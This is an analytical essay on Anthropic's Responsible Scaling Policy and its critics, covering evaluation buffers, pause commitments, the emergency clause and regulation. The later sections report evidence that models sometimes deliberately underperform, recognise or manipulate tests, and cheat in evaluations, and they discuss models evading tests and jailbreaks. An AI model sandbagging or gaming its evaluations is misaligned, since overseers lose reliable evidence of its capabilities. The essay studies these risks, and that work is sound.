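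In that report, Anthropic also raised its rating for hazards such as models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the rating went from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. These two ratings show that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

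## Whether the tests would give warning in time

Version 1.0 set no maximum acceptable risk, so Anthropic relied on its tests to show that a model was becoming dangerous while there was still time to act. Reviewers disagreed about how far to trust the tests.

### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic's policy required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required testing every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools people build around a model.

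Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so a training run counts double if it uses a technique that gets the same results from half the computing power. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it wasn't trained on.

Serious tests take time, partly because staff have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic wanted to be able to keep training in the meantime, and the sixfold safety buffer was meant to allow this.

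Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units of effective compute and the level of real concern is therefore 600. The worst case is a model that falls just short of triggering the tests.

| Point in training | Effective compute | Result | Growth left before the level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of tests | 99 | Not triggered | About sixfold |
| Next round | 396 | Triggered | About 1.5-fold |
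| Level of concern | 600 | | None |

If going from 99 to 396 units took six weeks on a fixed set of chips, going from 396 to 600 would take about four. If Anthropic kept training during the tests, it would have those four weeks to get the results.

A better way of drawing out a model's abilities could use up this margin without further training. If someone discovered a prompting method worth a doubling of effective compute, a model at 300 units, which isn't yet due for its next compute-based test, would immediately perform like one at 600. The tests allow for extra work costing up to 1% of training, but only with the best methods known at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that later improvements were hard to estimate, and saw a small risk that they could enable a stolen ASL-3 model to survive and spread.

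A sudden jump in ability would have a similar effect. If a dangerous skill is absent at 99 units and fully present at 350, the model has it for some time before the next scheduled test at 396. The buffer might also be smaller than Anthropic intended. If it were threefold, the dangerous level would be 300 units, and the model would pass it well before that test. Anthropic said it had chosen the 50% pass mark on the autonomy tasks to create the buffer, but it didn't explain why passing half the tasks should correspond to a sixth of the dangerous level.

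Barnes, whose group had advised on the tests, commented on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that she would be especially excited to see people argue that fourfold intervals were too large and that "we could blow past the intended capability limits". Anthropic suggested that it might test after every twofold increase at higher levels. With the same buffer, that would leave a threefold margin in the worst case.

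### Vaniver's objection

Vaniver listed the reliance on testing first among his criticisms. A test can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. If a model fails ten times to write a working computer worm, it may be incapable, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Anthropic conceded in version 1.0 of the policy that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what a model can do.

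Vaniver thought capabilities might appear suddenly, and wasn't convinced that Anthropic's rate of scaling between tests was cautious enough. He also thought the policy assumed that new capabilities come mainly from training, although people might find better ways to use a model after its release. He wanted Anthropic to promise more monitoring of released ASL-2 models to check that they still belonged at that level. The three-month tests partly address this.

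He next criticized the policy's approach to security. Before testing, nobody knows whether a new model is ASL-2 or ASL-3, but Anthropic could keep it under ASL-2 security, which only has to stop opportunistic thieves. If the tests then showed that the model could help terrorists, it might be too late to secure it. Even pausing might be risky, because news of the pause could leak from a poorly secured company, and thieves could infer that it had something worth stealing.

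A commenter who mostly disagreed replied that developers who test for signs of a particular capability should be able to notice them before the capability arrives. The commenter thought this buffer also solved the security problem, since a model that has only just triggered the tests isn't yet dangerous enough to need ASL-3 security. Vaniver asked what probability the commenter meant by "should". The commenter answered that Anthropic could make the probability almost as high as it liked by using more sensitive tests, so this was "an engineering problem" rather than a flaw in the policy's core assumption.

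That is a good answer for dangers Anthropic already knows how to test for. The company could make the tests trigger earlier by using easier tasks or a lower pass mark. But this would also produce more false alarms, and since an alarm can halt training, the company would have more reason to explain alarms away. More sensitive tests also wouldn't help against a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

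Vaniver agreed that buffers were useful but noted that some model would still be the first to cross from ASL-2 to ASL-3. He thought it safer for this to happen in a lab that already had ASL-3 security. He imagined Anthropic's researchers estimating a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in effective compute would produce a model that triggered the tests, and asked whether 10% was low enough to go ahead and what it would cost to secure the lab early.

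Version 1.0 does not settle whether the tests would give warning in time. Anthropic's private forecasts of whether a model would reach the next level were only meant to inform people such as executives and the board. If a company accepted a 10% chance of triggering the tests with its old security still in place, and did so five times, it would have about a 41% chance of triggering them at least once. It would then have to rely on the buffer being as large as it hoped.

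### A baseline that moves

The result of the misuse test also depends on what Anthropic compares the model with. Because the baseline in version 1.0 was search engines and textbooks, Anthropic could move a model from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if dangerous information became easier to find.

Vaniver thought companies could get around this too easily. If plans for a killer drone appeared on Google, he wasn't sure that would make it acceptable for a model to provide them. A company whose model leaked dangerous information would have an incentive to get the same information published elsewhere. And a search engine might report suspicious searches to the police, so a model that gave the same answer privately could still lower an attacker's risk of being caught.

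He suggested a fixed baseline, such as what search engines offered in 2021. He admitted a drawback, which was that a model held to a 2019 baseline might be unable to discuss the coronavirus. Anthropic has since done something similar for one threshold. In version 3.4, it suggests judging help with novel chemical and biological weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This stops the baseline from rising with each new model, but the baseline still includes the AI of 2023, which version 1.0 would have excluded.

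### Smooth progress and the 90% estimate

Mowshowitz was happy that Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and expected the autonomy tests to be good at detecting self-replication. But he thought the policy's assumptions about smooth progress and the size of the buffer were far too strong, even if models weren't hiding anything.

Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic could fix the scheme by adjusting the numbers if a model ever got past the buffer unnoticed. Twofold intervals and a tenfold buffer, for example, would raise the worst-case margin from 1.5-fold to fivefold, but he thought such a failure would mean that Anthropic hadn't understood how capabilities grow. He wanted it to respond by treating every later model as at least one level more dangerous than its tests indicated.

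Christiano was much more confident. He put the chance that the ASL-3 tests would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, even though he called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". A commenter in the same thread, who had advocated using autonomous replication as a test, gave a plausible reason for the estimate. Replicating is probably easier than almost anything catastrophic, such as developing superhuman weapons or organising a coup, so a model should trigger the test first. The commenter added that by the time a model triggered it, there would already be a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless the developer had much more comprehensive tests.

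This reasoning works better for autonomous AI than for misuse. A model might be able to explain how to make a pathogen before it could run a computer unaided, and Anthropic had no finished test for that.

It also isn't clear what Christiano's figure covers. If it covers all possible futures, it is weak evidence that the tests are good, because most of those futures may contain no catastrophe. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% could expect the tests to trigger first about 90% of the time even if they never triggered before an actual catastrophe. If he meant that more than nine in ten catastrophes would come after a trigger, he was making a much stronger claim.

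Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano argued that standards would be good enough if they flagged more than 90% of unsafe cases, and that nobody needs to classify every model reliably as safe or unsafe. The commenter he was answering thought 90% was too low, and pointed out that a stricter standard would mean a longer pause. Christiano worried mainly about what would happen after the warning, because he thought almost all the risk came from people failing to manage dangers they had already noticed.

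His forecast has held up so far. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and no irreversible catastrophe had happened before then. But the company had already stopped using the autonomy tasks as an ASL-3 trigger, so this was hardly a trial of the tests he had praised. One success is also too little evidence to tell a 95% chance from a 60% chance.

### Tests that companies are paid to pass

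In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka raised a different problem. He feared a company could earn permission to keep scaling by optimising for whatever safety benchmark it was given, without becoming safer. He didn't expect anyone to devise benchmarks that could withstand "billions to trillions of dollars of economic pressure" and much smarter AI.

Greenblatt thought researchers understood reasonably well how to tell whether a given use of a given model was an existential danger. If developers scaled up in steps of about a quarter of a GPT generation, he thought a test could give warning while the risk of doom was still below 1%, though getting the warning at 0.1% might be harder. He was less confident about models whose weights anyone could download, because later fine-tuning or better software could make them dangerous after the test.

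Habryka accepted this for a "randomly sampled" system, but not for one that a company had selected because it passed. A company could train a model to do badly on the five autonomy tasks without removing the abilities behind them. Greenblatt agreed that tests of when it was safe to proceed were very tricky. He was defending tests of whether a model had reached ASL-3 or ASL-4, and he didn't claim that even these would still work under heavy pressure to make a model look stupid. He said he hadn't thought much about that problem and that it seemed substantial.

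The distinction between those two kinds of test matters more as models improve, because once a model has dangerous capabilities, a developer needs some other reason to think it safe. Greenblatt put about a 70% chance on developers being able to show that early transformative AI couldn't do serious harm without getting caught, which would reduce the risk by a factor of three to five. He thought they were very far from being able to measure a powerful model's motivations. Habryka expected even showing that an AI couldn't do serious harm undetected to be much harder than Greenblatt did.

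Greenblatt later became more cynical and thought companies were unlikely to commit in advance to specific tests that they couldn't game. He preferred that they promise to let a third party see the internal evidence and publicly state the level of risk. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. Version 3.4 of the policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions. GovAI judged that the reports still relied largely on Anthropic's own account.

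### What happened to the schedule

| Version | When Anthropic must look again | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold, as an aim |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A fourfold increase in areas relevant to the risks, or six months of better methods | No figure; informal forecasts of further gains |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analyses for some significantly more capable or riskier models | No figure |

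The first change followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) disclosed that the company had finished one set of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out standard ways of improving a model's performance, such as getting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought that the risk was minimal and that its models were still well below the thresholds. But the omission illustrates Vaniver's point, since a low score can be the fault of the testers.

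Anthropic extended the three-month testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This may well have produced better tests, but it also gave people twice as long to find better ways of using a model. In version 2.2, Anthropic explained that it used elapsed time to measure those improvements because it had no better way to estimate them.

Anthropic had not established the sixfold buffer in one area. It thought this posed minimal risk for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that numerical predictions might become necessary later. It was therefore relying on the assumption that Mowshowitz had questioned, though nothing it reported in that review showed the assumption to be wrong.

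Other changes in the second version of the policy partly met Vaniver's objections. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next increase to less than fourfold until the ASL-3 measures were ready. The second version also required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise, a rule that mattered with Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.4 has no fixed compute interval, so nobody can recalculate the worst-case margin for it. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but it decides which models qualify. It also says it can't specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

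### Models that recognise tests

In 2023, Anthropic expected that a model at ASL-4 might conceal its abilities. Greenblatt also thought that AIs interfering with tests was a big problem, but that developers could mostly deal with it by first checking whether a model was capable of interfering.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since found that some models have part of this ability. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to. AISI had not yet found evidence of models doing so spontaneously. In December 2025 it published a study of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

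AI may also "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", as Anthropic warns in version 3.4. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, but its good behaviour when it suspects a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave the rest of the time.

Capability tests like those in version 1.0 are somewhat less vulnerable, because a model that recognises the test would still have to underperform deliberately to hide a skill. Vaniver's argument cast doubt on every result except a success, but AISI has found that models sometimes cheat in its tests. Its counts are minimums because its monitoring may miss cases. A tester who doesn't notice the cheating could credit a model with a skill it lacks. That error would at least make Anthropic too cautious rather than too confident, as deliberate underperformance would.

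AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, treats audits before release as one part of oversight, alongside monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. Vaniver had asked for similar monitoring after release. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends that developers consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect, because the models may have produced or altered it.

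## Whether the policy would ever make Anthropic stop

Version 1.0 of the policy committed Anthropic to stop training in some circumstances. It also let Anthropic judge whether those circumstances had arisen, finish the work that would end a pause, and amend the policy. Reviewers disagreed about how binding the commitment was, given these powers.

### The response procedure, branch by branch

In version 1.0, Anthropic set out what it would do once a model triggered the tests for the next safety level. Every branch of the procedure has a fixed step and at least one decision that Anthropic makes itself.

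| Situation | What Anthropic had to do | What Anthropic could decide |
|---|---|---|
| The next level's containment measures are ready | Activate them, then continue training | Whether the measures are sufficient |
| The measures aren't ready, and the tests prove too conservative | Pause, write new tests and update the policy before resuming | Whether the tests really were too conservative, and how hard to make the new ones |
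| The measures aren't ready, and the model is close to the next level | Stay paused until it has defined that level and put the measures in place | What counts as close |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights, investigate and change the policy | Whether to delete the weights |
| Customers are using a model whose abilities Anthropic underestimated | Stop offering it to new customers and assess existing uses | What counts as an emergency, and which extra safeguards are enough |

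Under the policy, Anthropic would not have to pause if its containment measures were ready. Even if a model far exceeded the threshold on every ASL-3 test, training would continue unless the model also showed signs of ASL-4. Anthropic's list of security measures included external reviews, but no outsider had to agree that the measures were sufficient.

If the measures weren't ready, the policy required Anthropic to stop and analyse the risk, but it didn't specify who would do the analysis. Anthropic could resume training if it concluded that the tests had triggered too early, meaning that the safety buffer was larger than sixfold and the model wasn't close to the next level. Mowshowitz called this a "takesies-backsies" clause. He thought a company could find it far too easy and tempting to dismiss an alarm this way, especially a less careful company that had copied Anthropic's rules. He also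 saw the opposite danger, that people who couldn't withdraw an alarm would try to avoid raising it. An independent check on withdrawals would have reduced the first danger without creating the second, but version 1.0 required only the board's approval of the updated policy.

The policy's strictest rule requires Anthropic to pause training when a model is close to the next safety level. Anthropic can't resume training by reinterpreting the tests, but it gives no figure for "close" and can end the pause by completing its own list of measures.

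Anthropic left open whether it would delete the weights of a model that passed the next level unnoticed. Mowshowitz wanted deletion to be automatic at ASL-4 and above, because the government, the shareholders or the model itself might prevent it if the company waited. Ideally, he wanted all scaling to stop until Anthropic knew exactly what had gone wrong. Anthropic promised to investigate and promptly change the policy, but it gave no separate condition for restarting training in this case.

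Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it usually wouldn't have to withdraw a model already in use. In an emergency it would add "the minimum additional safeguards needed" to keep serving existing customers. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to shut the model off first and then assess it, which he thought might often take only hours. If the alarm turned out to be false, some customers would be annoyed at having to use the previous model for a few hours. Under Anthropic's approach, a possibly dangerous model would keep running while staff assessed it.

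Anthropic probably never used the procedure in this form, because its models were still well below the thresholds when version 2.0 replaced it. The main test of the 2023 predictions is therefore what Anthropic did under later versions.

### Did any test result require a halt?

In autumn 2023, Wasil complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. Hubinger, who had helped draft the policy, answered that this was "patently false" and that Wasil clearly hadn't read the policy. He quoted its pledge to pause whenever Anthropic's ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply, along with the ASL-3 security goal, the requirement that expert attackers fail, and the definition of an ASL-3 model. He agreed that the safeguards were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

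One commenter thought that, of these quotations, only the definition of ASL-3 gave a clear and specific condition for pausing. To the commenter, the others seemed to amount to consulting experts, and none gave the length of a pause or the conditions for restarting. The complaint about restarting is unfair to the full policy, which gave no timetable but did specify that a pause would end when the containment measures were in place.

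Habryka agreed with Wasil and gave a better argument. He thought a real stopping condition should depend on what the model turns out to be like. The deployment measures apply after training, so they don't determine whether Anthropic stops scaling. The security measures come before training, but they are something Anthropic "can choose to do any time independent of how the facts play out". He couldn't imagine a situation in which Anthropic wanted to keep scaling but couldn't. He compared this with OpenAI's promise to spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) while training its next model. That promise was also costly, but he thought calling it a commitment to pause would be misleading.

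The ASL-3 security list supports his view. Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of the software it used in development, check cryptographic signatures when deploying software, store sensitive weights centrally, and sweep its premises for intrusions. This is a lot of work, but companies know how to do it, and Anthropic had already started.

A defender of the policy agreed that the commitment was relatively weak and that Anthropic could always end a pause with enough time and effort, since people know in principle how to do the security work. But Anthropic had also committed to having that security in place before it had an ASL-3 model. If the model came first, training would have to wait.

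The disagreement is easier to see with dates. Suppose a model triggers the tests in month *T* and Anthropic finishes the security work in month *S*. The length of the pause is then

max(0, *S* − *T*).

If the tests trigger in month 12 and the security work takes until month 20, training stops for eight months. If the company hires more security staff and finishes the work in month 11, there is no pause. Habryka was therefore right that a company with enough money and foresight can reduce the pause to zero, and the defender was right that a company without them would have to stop, as long as it kept its word.

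Other defenders saw nothing wrong with a pause of zero length, because a conditional pause should end once the safeguards are ready. The critic who thought people had oversold the policy accepted this definition, but objected that people who hear that a company has committed to pause will imagine a much stronger commitment than one whose conditions are fairly easy to meet.

A prediction market at the time gave a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would cause a pause of at least a month. The critic took this as some evidence that the commitments were more concrete than they had seemed. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Habryka's view that the company would never find itself unable to continue. One participant suggested that the market should resolve to "no" only once Anthropic reached ASL-4, because a security pause could still happen until then. Anthropic has since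 stopped using ASL-4, so that rule would leave the question open indefinitely.

### Firm limits on release, weak limits on training

Mowshowitz found "good hard commitments to deployment pauses with teeth" in the policy, but thought it lacked equivalent commitments for training. This distinction explains much of the dispute between Hubinger and Habryka, since several of the conditions Hubinger quoted were about release, while Habryka was asking about training.

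Under the policy, Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if leading experts tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe. A company can't guarantee that result by completing a checklist. The rule applied to every form of access, and Anthropic acknowledged that a model might be unable to pass if the company published its weights or let customers fine-tune it without moderation. In practice, this nearly ruled out openly releasing any ASL-3 model.

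As an exception, Anthropic could give a few vetted users access to dangerous capabilities, but only if they had a legitimate purpose that it couldn't separate from the danger and it could grant the access safely and with enough oversight. Anthropic's example was cancer research that depended on potentially harmful knowledge of biology.

The policy had no comparable test for training. Mowshowitz found no indication of what would make a model too dangerous to train or evaluate, provided that Anthropic secured the weights and didn't release the model. He already distrusted this approach for ASL-3 models, because staff who test a model read large amounts of its output and then act in the world, so a sufficiently capable model might do harm through them. By ASL-4, he would begin to worry about training itself.

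The positive case for safety in Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 was closer to what Mowshowitz wanted, since no amount of spending could guarantee that researchers could make such a case. But the sketch was a guess, so his distinction was accurate in 2023.

### Changing the policy

Anthropic could also avoid a pause by changing the rule that required it. The company had to publish any change before acting on it, and its board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could advise against the change but had no veto.

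Christiano, one of the trustees, thought this process would ensure the company made such decisions deliberately. He called it much better than nothing but would have preferred effective independent oversight. Mowshowitz wanted oversight only when a company was weakening its commitments. He accepted that this might make companies more reluctant to make commitments, but thought the protection was worth it.

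The trust could have had more influence through the directors it appointed, but it was slow to use that power. A forum commenter writing after the May 2024 Seoul summit complained that the trust had appointed only one director when it could have appointed three of the five. By then the trust was down to three trustees, none of whom had technical expertise in AI. The same commenter noted that Anthropic could revise the policy to require fewer safeguards, so the company only had to pause until it did. This objection is more basic than Habryka's original one because it applies even to safeguards the company can't build.

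### The emergency clause

Anthropic could have relied on its emergency clause instead. Campos thought this kind of exception "kills commitments". He called it the "white knight clause" because it lets a company that considers itself good race ahead to protect the world from worse companies.

He mainly argued that every company considers itself one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all say they needed to be at the frontier to make AI safe, while Meta and the French developer Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. The clause wouldn't restrain these companies because they could all invoke it. He also doubted that having to justify the decision to state authorities would deter much, because a government alert enough to object wouldn't have left a company to save the world. In any case, he didn't think a company should decide whether to increase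 the risk to everyone else.

Campos was mostly attacking the version that ARC Evals had suggested to developers. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of it.

| Policy | When a developer may loosen its restrictions | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' suggestion, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and it has tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
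| Anthropic, version 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, where AI would help with the defence | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make a serious case to the US government for regulation |

An ordinary commercial rival with poor security would probably meet ARC Evals' condition if the danger was great enough, but it wouldn't obviously meet Anthropic's original one, which required something like a "clearly bad actor" and an imminent catastrophe. Campos's charge was therefore too strong for version 1.0. It fits the second version much better. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had broadened the clause in that version, and concluded that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle.

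Anthropic doesn't seem to have invoked either version of the clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke it, but decided against this. He expected that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient enough. ARC Evals had hoped that invoking the clause would cause alarm, since its version required a developer to announce that its own models had become dangerous.

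### What the policy did at ASL-3

In version 3.0, nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic discussed the possibility of one developer pausing to add safeguards while others carried on, and wrote that this "has not yet arisen". As far as the public record shows, the policy had therefore never halted a training run. Short delays to a release are harder to rule out, because a company can spend a few extra days on testing without announcing it, though Karnofsky's long account of the policy's effects doesn't mention any such delays.

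The policy did change what Anthropic worked on. Karnofsky credited it with a concerted effort across the company to meet the ASL-3 security standard. Much of that effort went into limiting how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as model weights. He thought these limits were a pretty good bet, but he worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

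Karnofsky also described confusion about what the standard required. Some people thought it meant that even a skilled technical employee with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such people, and he believed Anthropic probably met this weaker requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

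Habryka had expected Anthropic to avoid a pause by completing a list of known measures. It did avoid one, but it also benefited from a goal vague enough that its own staff disagreed about whether it covered the hardest case. Anthropic was ready in time on the looser reading of that goal, but might have had to pause in 2025 on the stricter one.

The policy's effect on releases was clearer. ASL-3 models needed strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with dangerous weapons. Karnofsky believed Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy. Besides the research, staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved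 an exemption, and get partners to run the same checks. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a public commitment made it easier to get their help.

Karnofsky worked at Anthropic by then, and outsiders cannot easily check his account. But he was arguing for replacing the old policy, so his praise for it is more persuasive than his criticism. His account also fits Mowshowitz's distinction, since the rules on release seem to have accomplished more than the rules on training. Karnofsky remained unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks had been worth the effort.

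### The pause that Anthropic removed

ASL-4 would have been a much harder test. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have security against state-backed attackers ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

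In the earlier formula, *S* was now years later than *T*, and hiring more security staff wouldn't close the gap. Habryka had said of the ASL-3 list that he couldn't imagine Anthropic wanting to scale and being unable to comply. Two years later, the company expected to be in almost exactly that position at the next level. The policy did contain a real stopping condition, but Anthropic removed it before any model met it.

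Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Campos had predicted this kind of reasoning when he wrote about white knights, but he expected it to justify an emergency exception, and Anthropic used it to justify a general revision.

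Version 3.0 still contains some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
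| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These promises don't cover the situation Anthropic considered likely, in which several developers are closely matched and some are careless. If Anthropic goes ahead in that situation partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trust more formal power over the decision than it had under version 1.0, but the trust can still approve a report that describes the risk as high.

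GovAI thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny, and pausing would have credibly signaled danger. But GovAI was less concerned than some others, partly because it had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It preferred an honest revision to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

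Karnofsky gave another reason for the change, which bears on Mowshowitz's worry that alarms would be dismissed. Anthropic's staff knew that if they declared a model to be past one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause or slow down, which would hurt it badly. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Even so, the more a positive result would hurt the company, the harder it is to trust its staff to judge the results, a problem Mowshowitz had identified in 2023 from the policy's text alone.

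### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky argued that the policy was always meant to be revised. He had thought of the original as a first version, and said that a voluntary pause by individual companies had never been one of his main goals for scaling policies. He wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment was dishonourable. A rigid promise can also commit a company to work that turns out to do little for safety. He rejected the idea that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, noting that this revision took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025.

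The text of version 1.0 partly supports Karnofsky. Anthropic did reserve the right to amend the policy. But he also wrote that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, which is an overstatement. The only such language in version 1.0 was the emergency clause, which described a far more extreme situation than competitors having weaker policies. The broader warning came in the second version.

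A year of work is also a poor measure of how hard the policy was to change. Anthropic published version 2.2 only six weeks after version 2.1, while a large revision that many people would dislike took much longer. This suggests that the main obstacle was the reaction of staff and outsiders, and that the formal process added relatively little difficulty.

Habryka's reply was mostly about what Anthropic's employees had told people. He suspected that the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities, and had asked many employees about it. In almost every conversation, they told him that the scaling policy, unlike the earlier promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. None of them said that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies.

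Karnofsky accepted that complaints like this probably had some truth, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. The main one was Hubinger's 2023 reply to Wasil. Hubinger objected to his reply being used this way. He had been answering the claim that the policy left the conditions for a pause unclear. He said that the policy did make them clear, and that he had never argued Anthropic couldn't change them. Habryka answered that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, which nobody could have learned from the policy. In his view, a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can simply change the commitment.

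Hubinger is right about the policy's text, which Wasil read less accurately. But Wasil had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and quoting the policy could answer that only for someone who already trusted Anthropic not to change it. Habryka is a little too sceptical in the other direction. A promise that is embarrassing to withdraw still has some force, and this one seems to have led to security work and better protection against misuse while it lasted.

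Another commenter in the 2023 debate came closest to predicting the outcome, summarizing that Anthropic would plan ahead a bit, take the precautions it thought made sense, and "pause when they think it's a good idea". Karnofsky's position in 2026 is similar. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. But he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to a pause in advance, because he has very little confidence that anyone could write down the right conditions.

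## Whether the policy would help or hinder regulation

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. Many of the 2023 reviewers, including the policy's main supporters, already thought that voluntary promises wouldn't be enough and that governments would have to act. They disagreed about whether a policy like Anthropic's would make good laws more likely or give governments an excuse not to pass any.

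Christiano wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about scaling policies if he thought they made regulation harder. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Mowshowitz called this question the clear crux. He thought the policies would probably do more harm than good if they mainly served as a substitute for law.

### Hubinger's route from company policies to law

Hubinger gave the most detailed account of how voluntary policies could become law. He thought developers could already test reliably what a model is able to do, but that nobody knew how to test what it would actually try to do. His plan has four steps:

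1. Developers promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated targets for safety and security.
2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding rules on every developer.
3. Researchers learn to understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions, and governments make this kind of test compulsory.
4. A developer whose model might be able to take over must pass the test or stop scaling until it can.

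He offered this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast, and he worried that it could fail at any step.

Hubinger had several reasons for starting with companies. The strictest conditions apply only to models that don't exist yet, and companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought political influence grows with use, citing research on US presidents which found that passing one law makes it easier to pass the next. And he thought governments handle an industry very well when 80% of its companies have accepted a standard and the rest are continuing without it, because the solution is obvious.

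Hubinger thought the demand for a "pause" was too vague to act on. He wanted campaigners for a pause to press for scaling policies that contained their conditions for ending it. Those who wanted a permanent stop could ask for conditions that no company could meet. He also claimed that nobody was really advocating a six-month pause, though a commenter offered to defend one.

Hubinger called voluntary commitments one of the most effective ways to shape regulation, but the weakest part of his case is that he didn't name an industry where this had worked. The title of his post also invited people to read the voluntary policies as the pause. A reviewer who returned to the post in early 2025 thought this reading was wrong, but that the title might roughly fit scaling policies imposed through international regulation. Hubinger replied that he had stressed the role of government about as strongly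 as he could, since it was the second step of his plan.

### What Christiano thought regulators would gain

Christiano argued, more modestly, that regulators could draw on the experience of companies that already had scaling policies. A regulator who wants to require tests for dangerous capabilities needs to know which tests exist and what companies can do about a bad result. Christiano also thought the policies would help legitimise the idea that serious precautions might be necessary.

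He didn't want governments to wait for this. In his view, a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, perhaps by requiring better protective measures before anyone trained a larger model, or by limiting how fast effective compute could grow. But in most of the discussions of voluntary policies he had seen, the likely alternative was less action. Much of his case depends on that observation, and he gave no examples. He admitted he wasn't a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what experts thought.

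### Karnofsky's compromise

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10% to 90% if people developed advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. His ideal response was a global pause, backed by regulation, on training larger models, building more of the chips used to train them, and making major improvements in algorithms. He thought the pause might have to last decades, perhaps interrupted by short periods of careful scaling.

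Karnofsky doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce anything like this. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. Or a government might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving their algorithms and accumulating chips, so that progress would leap ahead once the ban ended. He guessed, with little confidence, that a moratorium passed into US law with broad public support would be good even without international enforcement, and that a poorly enforced pause by executive order, which the next administration would probably overturn, would be bad.

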